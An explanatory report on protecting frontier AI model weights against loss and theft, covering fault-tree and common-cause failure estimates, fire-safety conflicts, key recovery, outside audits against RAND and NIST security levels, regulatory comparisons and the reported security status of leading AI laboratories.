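A fault tree works backwards from a bad outcome to the failures that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for a missile launch system, and the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 combined fault trees with event trees to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents.

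For the example archive, the bad outcome is that the developer has no copy it can load. An OR gate sits below this outcome because any one of three failures is enough to cause it: every copy is gone, every key is gone, or nobody can run the software. An AND gate sits below "every copy is gone" because sites A and B must both fail. If each site has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed per year and the two are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent.

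Duplicates are rarely that independent. In 2011, a single tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 emergency diesel generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Karl Fleming, a nuclear engineer, had proposed a simple way to include such events in the 1970s, called the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also takes out all its duplicates. If each site has a yearly chance *p* of destruction, then for two or more sites:

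chance of losing all *n* sites = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers separate failures that happen in the same year. With *p* at 1 percent and β at 5 percent (both invented), two sites give:

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00059, or 0.059 percent

This is about six times the estimate for independent sites, and shared causes account for 85 percent of it.

Nuclear engineers estimate beta from decades of records on pumps, valves and generators, and values between 1 and 10 percent are common. Nobody has such records for weight vaults, so the developer has to justify its figure by listing what the sites share, such as a power grid, a flood plain, a maintenance contractor or an administrator who can wipe the drives at both sites.

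Using different equipment at each site lowers beta, but NIST's guidance, which the SL5 draft reproduces, warns that variety adds complexity and can lead to mistakes. For example, installing fire systems from different makers at two sites does more harm than good if the staff at site B have never learned to use theirs.

The same reasoning applies to theft. RAND calls for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, where each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If one administrator can switch off all eight layers, they are not independent and count as a single layer.

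### When a third copy is worth having

Extra copies also give thieves more targets. Suppose each site holds one copy, and thieves have an independent 0.1 percent chance per year (another invented figure) of getting readable weights from each copy.

| Sites, with one copy each | Chance per year of losing every copy | Chance per year of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.059% | 0.2% |
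| 3 | 0.050% | 0.3% |

The second copy lowers the chance of total loss by 0.94 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by 0.1 points, so it is worth having unless a theft would be more than about nine times as harmful as total loss. The third copy lowers the chance of total loss by only 0.009 points and raises the chance of theft by another 0.1 points, so it is worth having only if total loss would be at least 11 times as harmful as a theft.

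For a dangerous frontier model, theft is almost certainly worse than loss, so the third copy isn't worth having. Even the second is doubtful while the developer could restore the model from its 50 serving groups. But stealing a retired model would do little harm if public models have overtaken it in every dangerous ability, so a developer that has promised to preserve such a model may reasonably want three copies.

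The result depends on the assumption that a shared cause destroys every site. In the UAE, one of the three zones survived. If half the events that destroyed both sites A and B spared site C, the chance of losing all three would be about 0.026 percent. The third copy would then be worth having if total loss were about three times as harmful as theft.

Replacing lost copies quickly also reduces the chance of losing them all. The calculation assumes the developer doesn't replace a lost copy until the end of the year, so it counts separate losses at two sites in the same year as a total loss. If the developer replaces a lost copy within a week, the chance of losing both copies with two sites falls to about 0.050 percent. This matches the protection of a third site without giving attackers another permanent target.

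The example claim has three copies at only two sites, so the third protects against a failed drive but not against the loss of both sites. At 0.059 percent a year, the chance of losing both sites is about 0.12 percent over two years, which exceeds the claim's limit of 0.1 percent. A third site would lower this only to 0.1 percent, leaving no margin for other kinds of loss. Reducing what sites A and B share would work better. With β at 2 percent, the two-year chance is about 0.06 percent, which leaves room for the 0.016 percent chance of losing the spare key calculated earlier.

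The case should record how much worse the developer considers a theft than a loss, who made that judgement, and what would prompt a review of it. For example, shutting down the last serving group would make the archive much more important.

### Doors that open in a fire

When the power fails, a "fail-safe" electric lock opens and a "fail-secure" lock stays shut. Fire codes generally require that people inside a building can always get out, and protecting weights can't justify trapping someone in a burning room. The developer has three main options:

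- **A one-way door.** The lock stays shut from the outside, but a mechanical handle opens it from the inside without power. Intruders can't enter, but an insider can walk out with a drive.
- **A delayed exit.** US codes allow some doors to stay shut for 15 seconds while an alarm sounds. The delay has to end when the fire alarm goes off, so a thief who triggers the alarm can avoid it.
- **A controlled assembly point.** The doors open freely, but the drives are in a safe that stays locked, and people leave through a fenced yard where guards search them at a safe distance from the fire.

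A Red Zone's interlocking doors let people through slowly, so it may also need emergency exits, and the path analysis described earlier must include every exit. For the archive, the developer can combine a one-way door with a controlled assembly point.

The SL5 draft requires a custodian to escort anyone without the highest clearance, but firefighters can't wait for an escort and custodians shouldn't follow them into a fire. US rules for such situations let nuclear plants suspend security measures when an emergency requires it to protect public health and safety. A senior licensed operator has to approve the suspension first, and the plant has to restore the measures as soon as conditions allow.

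An AI developer could give one person on each shift the same authority. The case should record who that person is, what guards do while the normal rules are suspended, and how staff will search the room and check the drives before trusting either again. It should also include a procedure for letting fire inspectors in, so that they are not refused access as they were at Daejeon. Inspectors can do most of their work under escort while the drives stay in the safe.

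### Keys that someone can recover

The heat and power failures of a fire can trigger a device's tamper response as if the device were under attack, erasing the master key that every archive copy depends on. A saboteur could trigger the same response by shaking the device.

RAND's measures for SL5 include an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any system for retrieving keys. Thieves then have no backup key to steal, but a key erased by a false alarm cannot be recovered. The alternative is to keep shares of the key, which allow recovery after a false alarm, but spies could bribe or threaten the people who hold them.

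The developer can use different rules for different copies. A serving group can erase its keys with no means of recovering them, because the developer can load the model again from elsewhere. The archive's master key needs shares so that it can be recovered, because the developer relies on the archive if other copies are lost. Keeping these shares departs from RAND's measures for SL5, which is acceptable here because the example claim stops at OC4. A developer that claimed SL5 for the same archive would have to explain the difference.

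The case should record what triggers each key-erasing device, how often it has gone off by mistake in tests, and which copies of the weights staff could still load if every device at one site erased its keys at once.

### How far probabilities work for attacks

A thief may switch to site B because site A is better protected, but better sprinklers at site A do not make a fire at site B more likely. The 0.1 percent chance of theft per copy can therefore change as soon as the developer acts on that estimate. In 2008, a committee of the US National Academies criticised the government's bioterrorism risk assessment partly for treating terrorists' choices as random events.

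US nuclear regulators avoid this problem by assuming that the attack in the design basis threat takes place, then asking whether the plant can withstand it, so they don't rely on estimates of how often attacks will happen. A mock attack force tests the guards at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years.

A developer could run a similar scenario test by holding an unannounced fire drill at site A while a hired team tries to leave with a dummy drive. This can reveal problems that nobody would think to put in a fault tree, such as guards' radios that fail when the site loses power. But passing one test is weak evidence that the site would handle a different scenario.

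A bounding argument covers more attackers. If site A holds no keys and no readable weights, no fire there can reveal the model, whoever started it, and staff can check both conditions. Loss of the weights is harder to bound, because enough drones can destroy any building. The developer can put the two sites too far apart for any single event it has considered to reach both, but a state could attack both.

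When neither method is enough for a decision, the developer can calculate the probability at which its decision would change. If theft and total loss were equally harmful, the third copy in the earlier example would be worth having only if the yearly chance of theft per copy were below about 0.009 percent. A reviewer may be confident that the real chance is higher without knowing what it is.

### Joint safety and security assurance

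*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) argues against treating safety and security as one subject, which is easy to do in Chinese because the word *anquan* means both. It reviews several ways of connecting the two. In Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework, the safety and security teams work fairly independently and exchange information at set points, because their methods, language and outlook differ. Bloomfield and colleagues start with an existing safety case and examine how security problems affect it. The UK's National Protective Security Authority considers a safety case incomplete if it ignores security.

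Secrecy makes it harder to merge safety and security teams. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), a review of research on cars and other systems, notes that safety engineers usually have wide access to information, whereas security teams treat their threat analyses as sensitive. A fire engineer at site A may not be cleared to read the list of ways to rob the vault. The security team can still tell the engineer that a door must resist entry for 15 minutes, without explaining which attack it has in mind.

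Safety equipment can be a target. In 2017, attackers broke into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which were there to shut the plant down if conditions became dangerous. Investigators found the malware, known as Triton, after it caused an unexpected shutdown. In a facility that stores model weights, the fire panel can unlock doors and send guards outside, so the security team has to assess it even though the fire team runs it.

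US nuclear power plants have had to manage conflicts between safety and security under a specific rule since 2009. Before a plant changes its equipment, procedures or staffing, it has to assess whether the change could harm either one. For the example archive, this could work as follows:

1. The safety team and the security team each write their own branch of the case and list what they assume about the other's work. For example, the security team may assume that guards stay at their posts during an alarm.
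2. The teams exchange lists, and each marks the assumptions that its own plans would break.
3. They test the most serious combinations together, such as a fire alarm during an authorised opening of the vault.
4. Both team leaders sign any change to doors, batteries, alarms, keys or the number of copies. A plan to move batteries would then prompt questions about the contractors' fire training as well as their access to the vault.
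5. If the leaders disagree, a named executive who runs neither team decides, and the case records the reasons and the losing side's objection.

Some objections will turn out to be right, and a reviewer who can read them has a better chance of noticing in time.

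## Having the case checked and certified

Even when the safety and security teams check each other's work, the developer is still judging its own case. Customers, governments and people a stolen model could harm have reason to want an outside review. How useful that review is depends on what the reviewer examines.

### Checklists, tests and whole arguments

An assessor with a checklist records whether each required measure, called a control, is in place. At site A, the assessor might confirm that staff encrypt the drives, that a second person approves each request, and that someone checks the hashes every month. Checklists are fairly quick to complete, two assessors will usually agree, and customers can use the results to compare developers. But an assessor can tick every item and still miss a problem that the checklist doesn't cover, such as a second approver who works for the first.

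A perfect score on a long list is also hard to believe. If each of 262 controls has an independent 1 percent chance of being documented but not implemented (an invented figure), the chance that all of them are implemented is 0.99²⁶², or about 7 percent. At that rate, an assessor should expect to find two or three missing controls even at a careful company.

In a performance test, the assessor measures what the protection does, for example by flooding the outbound link, timing the guards or hiring a team to smuggle out a dummy drive. A test can expose failures that nobody thought to list. But it covers only the attacks the testers try, and staff who know what is coming can prepare. In 2004 the US Department of Energy's inspector general reported that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had seen simulations of the attack scenarios before a 2003 test, which made the results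 unreliable.

An assessor can also judge the whole argument, starting from the top claim and checking at each step whether the smaller claims, if all true, would be enough to support the larger one. This can reveal that the case covers a well-protected archive but omits 50 serving groups, which neither a checklist nor a test of the archive would show. But the result depends on how well the assessor reads the case. According to Haddon-Cave's inquiry, QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, supported signing it off without having read the underlying reports.

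The example case needs all of these checks. The assessor can use the argument to find the controls the top claim depends on, confirm that they exist, and then try to defeat them.

### The available yardsticks

AI companies don't yet measure their security in the same way. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), lists six standards and guides behind the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Two developers that claim to follow recognised standards may therefore have quite different security practices.

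The most detailed checklist for weights is the SL3 framework RAND published in August 2026. Its 262 controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and designed them so that developers could introduce them step by step. To finish within the six to 12 months RAND gives, a developer would have to introduce five to ten controls a week. If an assessor needed four hours to check each control (an invented figure), a team of five would take just over five weeks.

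Meeting SL3 would not establish the example claim, because the claim concerns state agencies. SL4 is the level that matches the claim, but RAND does not appear to have published a similar framework for it. An assessor would therefore have to start from SL3 and work out what a state could do that the 262 controls don't address.

The SL5 draft also builds on SP 800-53, partly so that organisations that already use the catalogue can see what is new. It isn't yet a complete checklist, because Thiergart and colleagues say it leaves out many measures that SL5 needs, including most of the controls in existing high-security standards. They want developers that have prepared to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

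NIST is working on overlays, which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to one type of system. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five, including one for AI developers, and lists model weights among the components to protect. NIST removed "AI" from the project's title in October 2026 to comply with an executive order. By then it had released a concept paper and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, but no draft of the one for developers.

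### Two controls and the evidence for them

The wording of a control often leaves a lot for the assessor to decide. The two examples below come from documents related to the SL3 framework, not from the framework itself. The first is from *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, another RAND guide, and the second is a control from NIST's catalogue that appears in the SL5 draft. The table applies both controls to the example archive, with a column for each assessment method in NIST's guidance: examining records, interviewing people and testing the control.

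| Control | Examine | Interview | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only." | The register, the access list, and the raw contents of each archive drive | Custodians, and the staff who cancel access when someone leaves | Have someone who is not on the list try to open the dummy file |
| "Implement cryptographic mechanisms to authenticate the following software or firmware components prior to installation", followed by a list that the organisation supplies | The list, the signatures, and the approval for each program | The people who can use the signing key | Try to load an unsigned program, then a signed one with a single byte changed |

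The second control can be strict or almost meaningless, depending on what the organisation puts on its list. Thiergart and colleagues list all code that runs on AI accelerators in a weight enclave. A developer that listed only the accelerators' firmware could pass the same control while running unsigned programs beside the weights. The assessor should therefore decide whether the list covers enough before testing anything on it.

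Assessors usually check a sample of records, so they can miss rare failures. Suppose staff approved 400 requests for access to the serving copies last year, and eight had no genuine second approval. A random sample of 60 would miss all eight about 27 percent of the time. Since staff open the archive only a few times a year, the assessor can check all of its records.

### How other industries inspect security

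Mitch and colleagues studied US compliance regimes, meaning systems of rules, checks and penalties, in several industries. These four are the most useful comparisons for weights:

| Industry | Who checks | Main sanction | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | NRC inspectors, who focus on plants with repeated or serious events | Fines, or loss of the operating licence | Mitch and colleagues describe no major failure of checking |
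| Chemicals | Homeland Security staff, who reviewed each high-risk site's plan | Corrective plans and penalties | The department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in over a decade, and the programme's legal authority expired in 2023 |
| Health care | The health department, through random audits, complaints and breach reports | Fines, prison in extreme cases, and a public list of large breaches | The number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose |
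| Defence contracting | At first, the contractors themselves | Loss of contracts | In 2019, auditors found that contractors lacked controls such as multifactor login |

The clearest lesson is that relying on companies to check themselves can leave basic security gaps undetected. The health department relied mainly on self-assessments at first. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many organisations lacked basic protection for electronic records. After the 2019 audits, the Defense Department began requiring many contractors to have an outside assessment before they could win a contract.

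Outside checks can fail too. Payment card companies rely partly on automated scans of merchants' networks. Researchers found that some scanners missed known weaknesses, so merchants with serious flaws still received certificates.

Sanctions work best when a company can't easily give up the regulated work. A nuclear operator without a licence has to shut down, but a contractor that dislikes the rules for classified work can look for other customers. Regulators seldom use their harshest penalties. More often they require a plan with deadlines for fixing each problem, and the threat of a penalty gives the company a reason to meet them.

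Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so even a small AI regulator could visit each of them several times a year. US health privacy rules, by contrast, cover more than a million organisations, and at one point there were only 60 people to investigate them, or about one for every 17,000.

### Smallpox virus and UK nuclear sites

After smallpox was eradicated, countries destroyed their stocks of the virus or handed them over, leaving two authorised repositories, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia. The World Health Organization (WHO) sends international specialists to inspect both, normally every two years. They have assessed each site against a 16-topic standard for managing laboratory risks. WHO publishes the reports after removing sensitive details. It can't fine either government or close a laboratory, so it relies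 on the two governments' consent and on pressure from other countries.

WHO inspects the places where smallpox virus is supposed to be. In July 2014, workers clearing a storeroom on a government research campus in Maryland found six forgotten vials from the 1950s labelled as smallpox, and at least two contained live virus. No inspection in Atlanta, however thorough, could have found them. An assessor of weights could likewise visit sites A and B and miss a checkpoint on a forgotten server. The assessment should therefore include the search for unregistered copies described earlier, and the assessor should choose some of the places to search.

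The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reviews something close to a security case. Each nuclear site must have a security plan that ONR has approved, and companies that transport nuclear material also need its approval. Since 2017, ONR has assessed plans against principles that describe the results it wants, such as a trustworthy workforce, but mostly leave the methods to the operator. The operator therefore has to explain why its methods are good enough.

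Once ONR approves a plan, the operator has a legal duty to follow it. In October 2024 a court fined Sellafield, the UK's largest nuclear site, £332,500 after it admitted cybersecurity failings over four years, including missed annual tests of its computer systems. ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses.

This kind of sanction suits weights particularly well because a regulator can show that a developer missed an annual test without waiting for a theft that might never be discovered.

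### Who can check a developer now

**The developer itself.** Under the SL5 draft, a company's chief security officer or site security manager approves its secure facilities, whereas the government approves rooms built to ICD 705. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Experience in health care and defence contracting suggests that it doesn't on its own. A security officer is also under pressure to approve a billion-dollar data centre that the company is waiting to open.

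A private auditor is more independent than the developer's own reviewers, but the developer usually chooses and pays it, and a firm that specialises in frontier laboratories has so few possible clients that losing one could ruin it. A regulator or an industry body could reduce the pressure to please the developer by assigning auditors and collecting the fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit with limited access to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels describe how thorough the audit was, not how secure the company is, and a certificate should state both.

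Giving assessors access is another obstacle. Daily Sabah reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called in December 2026 for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. An assessor with that much access learns where every copy of the weights is and which defences are weak, so the case should cover the risk that spies will target the assessor's staff and files.

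A government could assess the case, since intelligence agencies know more than any auditor about what foreign states can do. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers more access to government vetting programmes and teams that simulate attacks. But if the adversaries in the case include the developer's own government, that government can't be the only assessor.

Mitch and colleagues also sketch three compliance regimes for AI. In the strictest, Congress would create an agency with power over every developer of a high-risk model:

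1. The developer registers the model and assesses itself.
2. The agency assigns a risk level, based on the computing power used in training.
3. The developer submits a security plan, and the agency reviews it and inspects the sites.
4. The agency continues with audits, quarterly risk reports and its own simulated attacks. It can fine the developer or suspend its operations.

The second regime would cover only companies that want to sell to the US government, and the third would be an industry body that certifies its members. Mitch and colleagues expect the strictest regime to provide the most security and impose the largest burden. They expect the industry body to set weaker rules so that companies will join, though its members may know better which rules are practical. The contributors acknowledged in the SL5 draft include security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the draft may share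 some of the strengths and weaknesses of rules set by an industry body.

### Legal duties and voluntary promises

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

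The Code of Practice gives more detail on how a developer can meet this duty. A company that signs it promises to define a security goal that covers threats from both outsiders and insiders, keep a register of the devices and places that hold its weights, and have external reviewers check its security regularly. The protection must last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it also covers retired models kept in an archive. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model with public weights. This exemption is close to the condition suggested earlier for ending secrecy, but it doesn't compare each dangerous ability separately.

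California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification. The law sets no minimum level of protection and doesn't require an audit. Developers must report critical safety incidents, but the definition includes the theft of weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A developer may therefore have no duty under that provision to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

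In September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. How much it helps protect weights will depend on what standard the auditors use and whether they examine vaults and key systems.

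| | Status | What it means for weights | If the developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duty | Adequate cybersecurity | Fine from the Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Promise that helps to show compliance with the Act | A stated adversary, a register and outside reviews | The developer must show compliance in another way |
| California law | Duty | Publish a framework that covers unreleased weights, and follow it | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
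| White House accord | Promise | Internal controls and an outside auditor, in general terms | Damage to its reputation |

A developer could comply with all four without proving anything like the example claim. California's law could still help enforce a voluntary case, because a developer that commits to a yearly outside assessment in its published framework has to carry it out or risk a penalty.

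### Where the leading laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah notes that Reuters could not verify the report.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied the companies' security, was more definite. In Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, she says the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She said better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employees' access, which could slow the companies' research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

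Neither company directly disputed the rating in its reply. Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep cooperating on the problem. According to Gupta, Anthropic had already acknowledged in an August risk report that its protection was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods, and said it believed no leading developer had reached that level. OpenAI said that security is a priority and that it has several layers of protection, including some that use AI, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*.

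Anthropic's admission is better evidence than the anonymous rating, because companies rarely gain by exaggerating their weaknesses. The rating is plausible, since the SL3 framework was only three months old and RAND expected introducing it to take at least six months. But the public doesn't know who made the assessments, which version of the scale they used or which copies they covered. A single level for a whole company also hides differences within it, since an archive in a vault might withstand attacks that would succeed against a research cluster.

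Congressman Ro Khanna has requested data from the companies. He can't force them to answer on his own, but a congressional committee can subpoena them. The most useful data would be the date, scope and author of each outside assessment and the number of serious findings still unresolved. An attacker couldn't use any of this to work out where to attack.

### Whether levels measure resistance to attack

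Critics of formal security levels argue that they measure how well a company follows rules rather than how well it would resist an attacker. The US retailer Target passed its payment card assessment in September 2013, and about two months later thieves began stealing the details of some 40 million cards from its systems. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies can treat rigid standards as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume that finishing the list makes them secure. Levels can also skew spending, because a developer that needs one more control to reach SL3 may buy it before fixing a more serious weakness that the assessment doesn't cover.

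Defenders of the card standard reply that investigators nearly always find that a breached company was not fully compliant at the time of the theft. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators who already know how the thieves got in can usually find a broken rule. Mitch and colleagues could not say which kind of regime produces the best security, because so little data on results is public. RAND warned in 2024 against using its levels for compliance, but it has since written its SL3 controls in a format that auditors already know, which makes that use more likely.

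There are two stronger arguments for standards. The first is that most attackers use known methods, and known measures stop many of them. The British government cites insurance data showing that organisations with its basic Cyber Essentials controls make 92 percent fewer claims. Careful organisations are more likely to adopt the controls, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. The second argument is that standards change what competitors expect of one another. Mitch and colleagues argue that a company in a race may underinvest in security if it thinks its rivals are doing the same, and that a shared requirement reduces the disadvantage of being cautious.

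How strongly a security level supports the case therefore depends on the attacker. A verified SL3 rating would be substantial evidence of security against criminals, but it is only a minimum against a state agency that can study the published controls and look for a way around them. For that kind of attacker, the case has to rely on physical limits and adversarial tests. Certifying a level is still better than certifying nothing, provided the certificate lists the attackers it does not cover.

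### An assessor's sequence

For the example archive, an assessment could go as follows. The findings and deadlines are invented.

1. **Fix the scope.** The assessor and developer agree in writing on the claim, the three copies, the two sites, the journeys between them and the OC4 attacker. The assessor lists everything left out and records who is paying for the work.
2. **Check the evidence.** The assessor reads the argument from the top down and marks the claims that would bring down the whole case if they were false. For each of these, the assessor collects evidence directly, by reading a drive's raw contents or pulling a log from the key system, and doesn't rely on documents that the developer selected.
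3. **Attack the archive.** A separate team gets the help of one authorised employee, as the claim assumes, and several months to steal a copy of a dummy file. Only two executives know the dates. The team also tries combinations such as a fire alarm during an authorised opening of the vault.
4. **Report the findings.** Suppose the team fails to get the file but finds that one administrator can add approvers without a second person's consent. The assessor links this to the claim it undermines, which is that no single insider can decrypt a copy. If the report only said that 261 of 262 controls had passed, a reader would not know that the remaining one could defeat the case.
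5. **Set conditions.** The developer has 14 days to fix the approval software and may not open the archive until it has done so. The assessor then repeats the attack, because staff sometimes fix the example in a report and leave the underlying weakness. If the developer can't fix the problem, it has to narrow the claim.
6. **Issue a statement with an expiry date.** The statement gives the claim, the attacker, the exclusions, the remaining doubts and how hard the assessor looked. It lasts one year, so the two-year claim needs a second assessment halfway through. A public version leaves out the details that would help a thief.

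Some events should force a reassessment before the year ends:

| Event | What the assessor reviews | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a site, a cloud host or a fourth copy | The scope, and the evidence for the new location | No weights go there |
| Someone finds an unregistered copy | The search method, and who could have read the copy | The developer assumes that more exist |
| An official warns of a weakness in a cipher | Every key, recorded transfer and missing drive that depends on it | Staff stop transfers that use it |
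| Tests show that the model has a new dangerous ability | The choice of attacker and the period of secrecy | The archive stays closed |
| Thieves succeed elsewhere with a method that the case calls infeasible | Every judgement that relied on the method being infeasible | The statement is suspended |
| A custodian leaves on bad terms, or the company changes owner | Access lists, key shares and the independence of approvers | Two executives approve every opening |
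| The last serving group shuts down | The balance between theft and loss | Nobody destroys an archive copy |

The developer will usually learn of these events first and may prefer to keep them quiet. The contract should therefore require the developer to tell the assessor within three days, and should let the assessor publicly withdraw the statement if it doesn't. Employees should also be able to report an event directly to the assessor, with protection against retaliation.
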